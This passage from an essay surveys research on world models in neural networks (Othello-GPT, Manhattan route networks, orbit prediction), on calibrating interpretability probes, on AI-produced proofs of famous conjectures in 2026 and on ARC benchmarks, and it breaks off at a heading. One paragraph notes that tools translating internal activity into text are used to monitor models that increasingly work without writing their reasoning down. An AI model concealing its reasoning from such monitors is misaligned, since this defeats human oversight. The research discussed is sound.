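In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or F4, with no mention of a board, colours or trapping.

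Othello-GPT's top-rated move in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. At the seventh of the eight layers, the best kind of probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26.2% wrong on a network with random weights (the numbers that training normally sets), and always answering "empty" would get 47% wrong. Even a random network therefore preserves enough information about the moves for a probe to beat guessing easily, so the evidence that the trained network represents the board is the gap between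 26.2% and 1.7%.

Next, Li and colleagues edited the board state that the probe decoded from the network's activity. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activity until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat the adjustment at every later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the original disc. If the edited board had eight legal moves, they took the eight moves the network now rated most likely and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves left out.

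The count averaged 0.12 over 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, compared with 2.68 if the edits had made no difference. Each illegal move counts twice because it displaces a legal one, so the network predicted about one illegal move in every 17 positions. The count was even lower over 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, averaging 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edits.

This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses the board. The researchers adjusted the activity only to change the probe's reading, without using any information about which moves would become legal, so the network's predicted moves could easily have stayed the same or become nonsensical. No game in the training data could have passed through the impossible positions, so the network can't have memorised what to do in them.

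### Black and white, mine and yours

Li and colleagues also tried simpler, linear probes, which can only multiply each number in the activity by a fixed weight and add up the results. These probes were wrong about at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than on a random network, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

But the problem was that the discs had been labelled by colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, labelled them by whether they belonged to the player about to move. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes could read the board, and the researchers could control the network's moves by simply adding to or subtracting from its activity. A linear probe has trouble with colour because a signal for "mine" means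 black on black's turns and white on white's turns, and a fixed weight can't allow for both.

This is a case of theory-ladenness. The researchers had labelled the pieces black or white, while the network had learnt to represent them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. If the researchers had tried only linear probes with black and white labels, they might have concluded that the network did not represent the board.

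Looking inside a model doesn't automatically avoid the regress. A defender can say that a probe found nothing because it was too simple or had the wrong labels, and a sceptic can say that a more powerful probe found the board only by working it out from traces of the moves, much as a good player could from a list of them. To judge the probe, people would then need to know already whether the model represents the board. The comparison with a random network and the effects of the edits gave other reasons to trust the probe of Othello-GPT. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later extended the finding to other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that the models had learnt very similar features of the board.

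### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, set a different standard, based on the model's outputs rather than its internals. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules about which moves are valid in each state and where they lead. A model has recovered such a world if, for every state and every sequence of moves leading to it, the continuations the model can produce are exactly the valid ones. In practice, they say a model can produce a continuation if the model gives every step in it a probability above 1%.

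Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to show why checking single moves is not enough. The board has seven columns and, say, 1,000 rows, and the players keep dropping discs until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Their distinction test checks whether, after two sequences that lead to different states, the model allows different continuations wherever the rules do.

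Their main example is a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks on lists of compass directions between a starting point and a destination. One network learnt from shortest routes and another from random walks. On new trips, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could usually read the current intersection from either network, compared with only 10% of the time from an untrained one.

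The researchers also tested the original Othello-GPT and a version that Li and colleagues had trained on tournament games. The table's Othello probe results come from Li and colleagues and refer to single squares. The detour results show how often a network still completed a valid route or game when each of its moves had a 10% chance of being replaced with another valid one.

| | Othello, random games | Othello, tournament games | Manhattan, random walks | Manhattan, shortest routes |
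|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the state correctly | 98.3% | 90.6% | 99% | 91% |
| Compression | 98% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Distinction (share of real differences found) | 100% | 27% | 100% | 20% |
| Valid despite detours | 97% | 5% | 100% | 8% |

The original Othello-GPT does well on every measure, so people who accept either standard can agree that it has a world model of Othello. The dispute is over the network trained on tournament games. A probe of that network reads over 90% of the squares correctly, far more than a probe of a random network, but the network's compression score is zero.

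Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that best fitted the routes from the random-walk network. It contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A network with a perfect map might still make occasional slips, as critics said of the Tower of Hanoi. To test this, the researchers corrupted routes from the real map at the network's error rate. The map they drew from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random slips.

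The compression score needs more caution. For each pair of sequences, the researchers try 30 complete continuations, and a single disagreement counts as a failure. If each continuation had 30 steps, a network that misjudged one step in 200, independently each time, would pass only about 1% of the time (0.995^900). Although Vafa and colleagues report that the number of continuations made little difference to their results, and Othello-GPT's 98% shows that a network can meet the standard, a score of zero doesn't mean that a network has almost no representation of the board.

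In tournament games, the moves leading up to a position can also reveal how strong the players are, so even a perfect predictor should sometimes predict different moves for the same board. It would fail the compression check despite representing every disc's position correctly. Similarly, training only on shortest routes does little to make a network give a legal but roundabout turn a probability above 1%. For these networks, the checks partly measure how widely the training data covered the legal moves.

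The detours show that such gaps can matter in practice. The shortest-route network was excellent until a detour forced it off its route, and then it was nearly useless. But the random-walk network handled the same detours perfectly despite failing the compression check half the time, so a somewhat incoherent map may be good enough for most journeys. Its performance fell only when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its moves, after which 74% of its routes were valid.

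Othello-GPT and the Manhattan networks were not trained on ordinary text, so they show what this kind of network can do but are weak evidence about any particular chatbot. Vafa and colleagues also tested several large language models on puzzles about which of three people sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved all the puzzles whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave it pairs of different but equivalent sets of clues. For 79% of the situations they tried, they found a further statement that it accepted after one set and rejected after the other.

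### Newton's law and the model of the planets

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a third standard, based on how a model learns. A few examples never determine a general rule, so any system that learns from them must favour some generalisations over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. By the new standard, a system has a model of a world if its inductive bias favours rules that depend on that world's state.

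To test this, the researchers repeatedly train a model further on small artificial datasets. With Othello, they might label every board "yes" or "no" at random, show the model some games with the labels of their final boards, and ask it to label other games. They then calculate two quantities:

R = P(same answer | same state)

D = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A model that relies on the board should have a high R, since two games that end in the same position must have the same label. D is necessary because a model that answered "yes" every time would get a perfect R but a D of zero. For worlds whose states vary continuously, the researchers use a more general version and calibrate it with an "oracle", a learner with direct access to the true states.

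They applied this to planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton explained the paths by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and could use the same law for other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits, and it predicted the positions of planets accurately even in solar systems it had never seen. They then gave it a small number of examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, and the formula they found to describe those predictions was a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data. The network seemed to have learnt to predict orbits, as Kepler could, without learning the law Newton used to explain them.

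They also tested networks trained on Othello. These generalised more from which next moves were legal than from the full board, so they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A network could therefore have a representation of the board that researchers can read and edit, yet make little use of it when learning something new.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. Before training, the network had no indication that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and even after 20 billion tokens it had learnt this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues probed it for the planet's position, a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without a precise position, the network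 can't work out the planet's distance from the sun, which it needs for Newton's law.

So they trained networks on ordinary coordinates, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. These networks learnt to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When the researchers also restricted a network to the most recent positions, they found a representation of Newton's force inside it. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives the next position r from only the last two:

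r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ × Δt²

Here G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the sun. The last term comes from the force. A network can simply continue the curve if it has a long record of the orbit, but it has much less to extrapolate from if it has only the last few positions.

Liu and colleagues identified a specific fault in the test, removed it and got a different result, which is what a fair appeal to an auxiliary assumption requires. Their result refutes the claim that the earlier failure showed this kind of network can't learn Newtonian mechanics by predicting positions. But by hiding the distant past, they gave the network part of the answer, since it is a substantial fact about physics that the distant past doesn't matter. They also describe the earlier finding as a failure to represent forces internally, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested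 how the network generalised from new examples. Finding the force in a network's activity meets a standard like Li and colleagues', but it doesn't establish that the network would rely on the force when learning a new task.

Much of this dispute would disappear if people said which standard they meant. Someone can consistently believe that Othello-GPT has an internal board that researchers can edit, that its tournament version treats identical boards differently, and that networks like these make little use of the board in new tasks. The editing experiments matter most for whether predicting the next token can ever produce more than a list of correlations, while detours and new tasks matter more for anyone who wants to use a network for navigation or scientific discovery.

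### Whether internal evidence outranks behaviour

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that researchers know too little about language models to infer a model's method from its behaviour, so internal evidence should count for more. Othello-GPT fits this argument well, because its legal moves were compatible with a huge collection of rules of thumb and the edits made that explanation much less plausible. But with the Manhattan networks, behaviour was more revealing than internal evidence. The probe found the right intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-route network, which looked like good evidence of a map until the researchers introduced detours. A probe that finds the current location is weak evidence that the network has the streets in the right places.

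Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't interpret internal activity without studying behaviour. Their main example is belief. Several groups have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, hoping to find where a language model represents truth. One early probe failed on statements containing negations, so it had not found truth in general. Later probes did better, but Friedman and Duede point out that other labels, such as "widely believed by experts", would fit nearly the same statements. A probe that appears to detect truth may therefore be detecting one of these other properties.

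They also distinguish believing something from accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance can change with the practical stakes, while belief should change only with the evidence. Both affect what a person says and does, so it would be hard to tell them apart using a probe trained on a fixed list of statements. Researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and observe what the model does.

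This is a good objection to relying on probes alone, and it applies even to the best internal evidence. The edits to Othello-GPT were convincing because they changed its moves, and moves are behaviour. But nobody could have obtained that evidence by giving the network more games, since no game leads to an impossible board. Researchers could also combine the two methods to study belief, by checking whether the probe's reading changes when only the stakes change. Friedman and Duede want to integrate internal tools with behavioural tests, so they differ from advocates of internal evidence mainly on where to start.

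### How to calibrate a probe

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that the same thing happens with neural networks. Probes, and even some causal methods, have produced plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learnt nothing.

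A random network is therefore a useful known negative. If Li and colleagues had reported only that a probe on Othello-GPT read 98.3% of squares correctly, readers couldn't have known how much of this was due to training. Méloux and colleagues would go further and treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error, that has to outperform specific alternatives, because a trained network can outperform a random one for reasons unrelated to the researchers' favoured explanation.

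Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, check whether a probe has learnt the task itself rather than found the answer in the model's representations. Suppose a probe has to tell nouns from verbs. In the control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "river" might always be a 1 and "sing" always a 2. The model can't have learnt these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. A score of 97% on nouns and verbs is weak evidence about the model if the probe also scores 95% on the arbitrary labels, but much better evidence if it scores only 60% on them.

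Neither check provides a known positive, but researchers can get one from a network built to run a known algorithm. In 2023 a group at DeepMind released Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into the weights of a network. If the program counts the brackets in a text, a good method should find the count at the layer where the program computes it, and should not find quantities that the program never computes. Researchers still have to assume that the known case resembles the disputed one, as physicists did when they injected pulses into Weber's bars. A sceptic could reasonably doubt this, because networks that learn from data are usually much messier than networks that people design.

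These checks work best for properties that researchers can label without consulting the model. Anyone who knows the rules of Othello can say which squares are black, and a map shows where a route has led. Researchers have no comparable way to label a language model's activity as "reasoning" or "not reasoning". They could label it by whether the model got a hard problem right, but a sceptic would reply that the probe had learnt to recognise successful retrieval. Answering that objection would require a test of reasoning that both sides already trusted. Examining a model's internals can therefore settle whether it tracks a board or carries a digit in a sum, but whether it reasons in general still depends on which tests one accepts.

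### More modest aims

The most ambitious response would be to explain everything a model does, so that researchers need not rely on probes for single properties. Two groups have moved away from this aim. Google DeepMind's team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could measure. Anthropic's team had long hoped to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a complete account has proven difficult and that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

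Part of that research translates internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The need for them is growing because newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A fluent translation can be wrong, so these tools need the same kinds of checks as probes.

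Cammarata makes a less modest claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that people can now understand most of the individual units, or neurons, in models with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Researchers had long thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of that early model's apparent muddle to design flaws and weak tools. In models with ordinary design improvements, he finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

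He calls this a working hypothesis. Someone who finds a neuron easy to interpret may only have found a plausible story about it, as the salmon's investigators could have. A stricter test would be to describe what each neuron does, then use the description to predict how altering the neuron will change the output. The test would also include some neurons from a random network, without telling the people who write the descriptions.

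## Problems whose answers nobody knew

A language model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found. An unsolved problem in mathematics also needs no test designer, because mathematicians posed it for their own reasons, often long before language models existed, and agree on what would solve it. In autumn 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous ones. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a few hours apart.

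### The determinant and the permanent

VP ≠ VNP concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, called a matrix. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger matrix, both calculations use every possible product that contains exactly one entry from each row and each column. The permanent adds up these products without changing their signs, while the determinant puts a minus sign in front of half of them before adding.

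Leaving out the minus signs makes the calculation much harder. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion of these products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. The best known methods for the permanent take about a million steps for 20 rows, and the number roughly doubles with each extra row. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

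Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent by addition and multiplication takes at least this many steps:

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

Here c is a positive constant. A fixed power of n, such as n³, can be written as 2^(3 log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n. So the number of steps grows faster than every power of n, as Valiant had conjectured. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the bound would exceed n³ only for tables with more than 134 million rows. OpenAI's proof has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls this the year's most important result in his field so far.

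The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In the version Aaronson considers easiest to understand (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), we pretend that each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln(x). This predicts about 78,600 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498. Under the hypothesis, the prediction's error grows at most slightly faster than the square root of the number we count up to.

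### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians confirmed these results with Lean, a computer language for writing proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are far too many steps to check by hand, so a program checks them.

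A formal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, then uses the distributive law to turn their sum, 2m + 2n, into 2(m + n). Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs, checks that the law is already established, that 2m + 2n has the form the law applies to, and that the last line is what the theorem requires. If a step is missing, it rejects the proof. The result does not depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on whether the writer understood it.

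A proof can pass this check and still prove the wrong thing. According to Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, one also has to check that nobody has slipped in extra axioms and that the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language. The Unique Games proof was one of 722 papers that OpenAI released together, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with Lean code. The same blog, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), notes that for around 38 of 290 theorems the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did. Three papers without Lean code contained a sign error, and OpenAI retracted them.

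*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers checked the 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis within about a day. Alpöge took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, where specialists had already vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that his code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

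The checkers can also have bugs, and some have let Lean accept a proof that 0 = 1. AI models found several more in 2026. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians therefore run a proof through several checkers by different programmers, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. He also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof.

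None of these writers discusses Collins's regress, but their checks avoid it. A checker that accepts 0 = 1 is faulty regardless of what anyone believes about prime numbers, so false statements serve as known negatives, which Weber's critics lacked. The series of checks ends with the proof that con-leche is sound, which assumes set theory, and nobody in the dispute over language models rejects that assumption.

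### What the proofs take out of the dispute

Sceptics and optimists can now agree that the systems succeeded, without arguing about whether the puzzle had a solution or whether the grading program was fair. The systems also could not have copied the answer, because no proof had been published. The closest thing was a 940-page manuscript by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as a different approach that is, by Masullo's own account, far from ready.

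Some people dispute the proofs anyway. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson complains about critics who call a proof wrong because the Lean code contains unused sections or differs slightly from the written version. Neither fault would make the theorem false. A critic can show that such a proof fails by pointing to the step that fails, which is a much more definite task than showing that a reasoning test was unfair.

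However, while proving an open conjecture shows that a system had whatever the proof required, failing to prove it shows very little, because the best mathematicians had failed too and the conjecture might even be false. Mathematicians haven't solved the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, but nobody concludes that they can't reason. Sceptics therefore still need other tests to show that a system lacks an ability.

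### Whether recombining old ideas is reasoning

A sceptic can accept all of this and say that the systems searched through combinations of known techniques until Lean accepted one. Blind search is not a serious possibility, because a proof with 1,000 steps and only ten plausible choices at each would have 10^1000 candidates, and rejecting the bad ones doesn't show where the good ones are. Something in the model must have directed the search, and the remaining question is whether it deserves to be called reasoning.

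The proofs certainly recombine earlier methods. According to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP uses a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases, then handles one of them by diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls the oldest trick in the book. Alpöge writes that his argument derives from one that Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. But people also prove theorems by combining earlier methods, so if recombination doesn't count as reasoning, much of human mathematics doesn't either. Complexity theorists had also known about diagonalisation for decades without finding the VP ≠ VNP proof.

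The Unique Games proof is harder to describe as recombination. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, sent her first impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a recursive construction unlike the codes that researchers had been using. Every proof is built from a few basic kinds of logical step, so a defender of Kambhampati's approximate retrieval could say of any proof, not just this one, that it consists of familiar pieces at some level.

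### How much people contributed

In an account that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge divides the credit between himself and Claude. He planned to combine two very different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Among other things, Claude proposed how long a certain chain of transformations should be, a suggestion Alpöge expects to astonish other mathematicians. The work took about six weeks, counting from an OpenAI result that he lists as the first advance.

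Zhang (2026) reports in *Two Major AI Companies Publish Proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the Same Day* that Anthropic credits its proof to an internal version of Claude, which also wrote the paper and the Lean code. Some university researchers also credit AI with their results. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a faster way to connect all the points of a network at the lowest total cost, a problem open for decades. They checked and simplified the argument, but Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The university researchers' testimony is good evidence because researchers usually gain more by claiming an idea than by crediting it to others, though employees of an AI company may have the opposite incentive.

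Lean can't settle any of this, and a dispute in biology shows how hard it is to settle without a full record of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. In October, CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

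Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had already told The New York Times (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*) that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Two groups that search the same databases may also find the same thing independently. Dated copies of the agents' instructions would help decide between these explanations, but further study of the enzymes would not. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do.

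The same worry could arise in mathematics, because Lean would accept a proof even if it depended on an idea from somebody's private conversation with a model. The proofs of autumn 2026 rule out copying from a published proof, but they don't by themselves rule out an unacknowledged hint.

### The complaints in "The Refutability Gap"

*The Refutability Gap*, a paper from MIT published in January 2026, argues that claims about language models deriving new science were not yet proper scientific claims, because nobody could have refuted them. It gives several reasons. Outsiders can't search the training data to see whether a finding is new. Companies keep changing their models, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Researchers don't publish their conversations with the model, so readers can't tell where the ideas came from. They also seldom report failed attempts, or what would have happened without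 the model, so the successes may give an exaggerated impression.

The proofs largely answer the complaint about novelty. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so it is very unlikely that one was already on a web page without anyone noticing. Individual steps may still have come from obscure sources.

Such problems only partly address the complaint about repeatability. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check of the Riemann proof, but outsiders can't rerun an internal version of Claude to see whether it would find the proof again. The proof of VP ≠ VNP comes closer to a replication, since two companies' systems proved it on the same day and reached different bounds. Aaronson thinks the two methods look similar, which one might expect of models trained on the same literature.

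The complaint about missing conversations is still valid. Alpöge's description is candid and generous to Claude, but it is one participant's recollection. A complete transcript would let other mathematicians judge how much his plan had narrowed the search.

OpenAI has disclosed some information about failures. Its 722 papers solved 372 major problems, and Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that this was under 10% of the problems the system had attempted. If so, it tried more than 3,700. That success rate is extraordinary for problems that had defeated specialists, but one can't infer from the list of successes that the system would solve the next problem somebody cares about. Selection is less of a worry with the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had said for decades that solving it would signal very powerful AI, so nobody can say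 that the companies chose it afterwards because it turned out to be easy.

Whether the paper's central complaint applies now depends on the claim. The claim that AI systems can prove important theorems that people could not was open to refutation, and it turned out to be true. But nobody can refute the claim that AI systems reason until someone specifies what would count against it.

### From theorems to general intelligence

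In February 2026, before any of these proofs, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level general intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* they say that general intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of ability. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking, since no person is good at everything and an intelligent alien might think differently from us. We judge other people's intelligence by what they do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines by the same kind of evidence. They think the best language models qualify by that standard.

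The proofs of autumn 2026 strengthen the part of this argument about depth. The best reply extends Fodor's point that a task may require intelligence when a person does it but not when a machine does. When a person proves a great theorem, we infer that she can probably also explain it, notice a bad citation and learn an unfamiliar subject, because these abilities usually come together in people. We have less reason to infer the same about a model that proves one.

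Moshkovitz, for example, thought the construction in the Unique Games paper remarkable but found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI. She found that its citations were often irrelevant and that it borrowed results without explaining why they could be used. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Few people able to invent such arguments would present them this badly, although some brilliant people do write badly, and a very long proof may have no short explanation yet.

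Chen and colleagues can answer that this is only an unfamiliar mixture of strengths and weaknesses, which their definition allows. That is consistent, but it makes "human-level intelligence" less informative, because a listener who can't assume the usual human combination of abilities can't use the phrase to predict what the system will do in a job nobody has tested it on. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI because a program can check every answer, so a system can discard millions of mistakes and present only what passed. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work for anything people can definitely test. If he is right, the proofs are good evidence about writing software to a precise specification and weaker evidence about advising a family or judging a political risk.

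### Who changed their mind

Fortnow, a sceptic, wrote in 2022 that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, and that computers were a long way from filling in and verifying the details of his informal proofs. He quotes that passage in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog, and admits he had failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs themselves within five years.

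In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he writes that he still doesn't expect to see a proof that P and NP differ in his lifetime, by man or machine. Such a proof would have to show that every possible fast algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he thinks nobody has a good approach to this. He likens using language models on the problem to getting "many cavemen working together to get to the moon". He thinks VP ≠ VNP doesn't help much, because it covers only programs that add and multiply, which may be far weaker than ordinary ones.

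A reader named Patrick objected in the comments that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months. He added that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, must once have looked just as hopeless, because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved it. The objection to Fortnow's confidence is fair, though it gives no reason to expect a proof soon.

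Aaronson has moved further, writing in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". An OpenAI proof of a limit on how fast any method can multiply large matrices impressed him most. He had never expected proving such a limit to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. He and Fortnow accept the same theorems and still expect different things, but a proof of P ≠ NP in the next few years would show that Fortnow was wrong. Continued failure to find one would count only slowly against Aaronson, because he gives no date.

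In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson harshly criticizes people who dismiss each AI achievement once it has happened, deny that they ever doubted it, and promise to reconsider when AI does the next thing. He is right about anyone who does this. But a person who has always said that understanding requires conscious experience has not changed her position, because she never predicted that a machine would fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis. People who did predict that owe an explanation. Fortnow gives one for his own old forecast in a single paragraph, by quoting it and saying which part was wrong.

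## Tests agreed before the result

Because Fortnow had written down his old forecast, he could say which part of it had failed. Test designers can similarly state in advance what a pass would mean. One well-known attempt is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the software engineer François Chollet published in 2019. He wanted to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying much on prior learning.

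### Chollet's puzzles

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes one puzzle in which the rule is to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he wanted puzzles where earlier practice would help little. They rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Each has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one shouldn't help with another. He made 1,000 puzzles, published 800 and kept 200 hidden for scoring.

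In the first contest, in 2020, the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations. Hardly anyone would call that program intelligent, so it serves as a known negative, showing that a score of 20% is no evidence of fluid intelligence. A 2024 contest offered $600,000 for a score of 85%, and the best entry reached about 54%. That December, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a new hidden set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

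His organisation, ARC Prize, reported the result in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and announced a harder version in the same post. A third version followed in March 2026.

| Version | What the solver does | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from a few grids | About 20% (2020 contest) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Does the same with more complicated rules | 24.03% (2025 contest) | 91.25% (2026 contest) |
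| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Plays unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.50% (best model at launch) | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the test software |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figures. It also reports that a tiny network with 76 million adjustable numbers scored 35.69% on a public leaderboard for the second version. The network was trained from scratch, so it had none of a language model's general knowledge. Like the program of 2020, it suggests how high a narrow system can score. The entry that scored 91.25% did far better, but it was also built for the contest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It combined a compressed language model with separate agents that wrote and tested programs, and with software that revised their answers. Such scores depend on the engineers'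 ingenuity as well as the model's ability.

### How the hidden puzzles wore out

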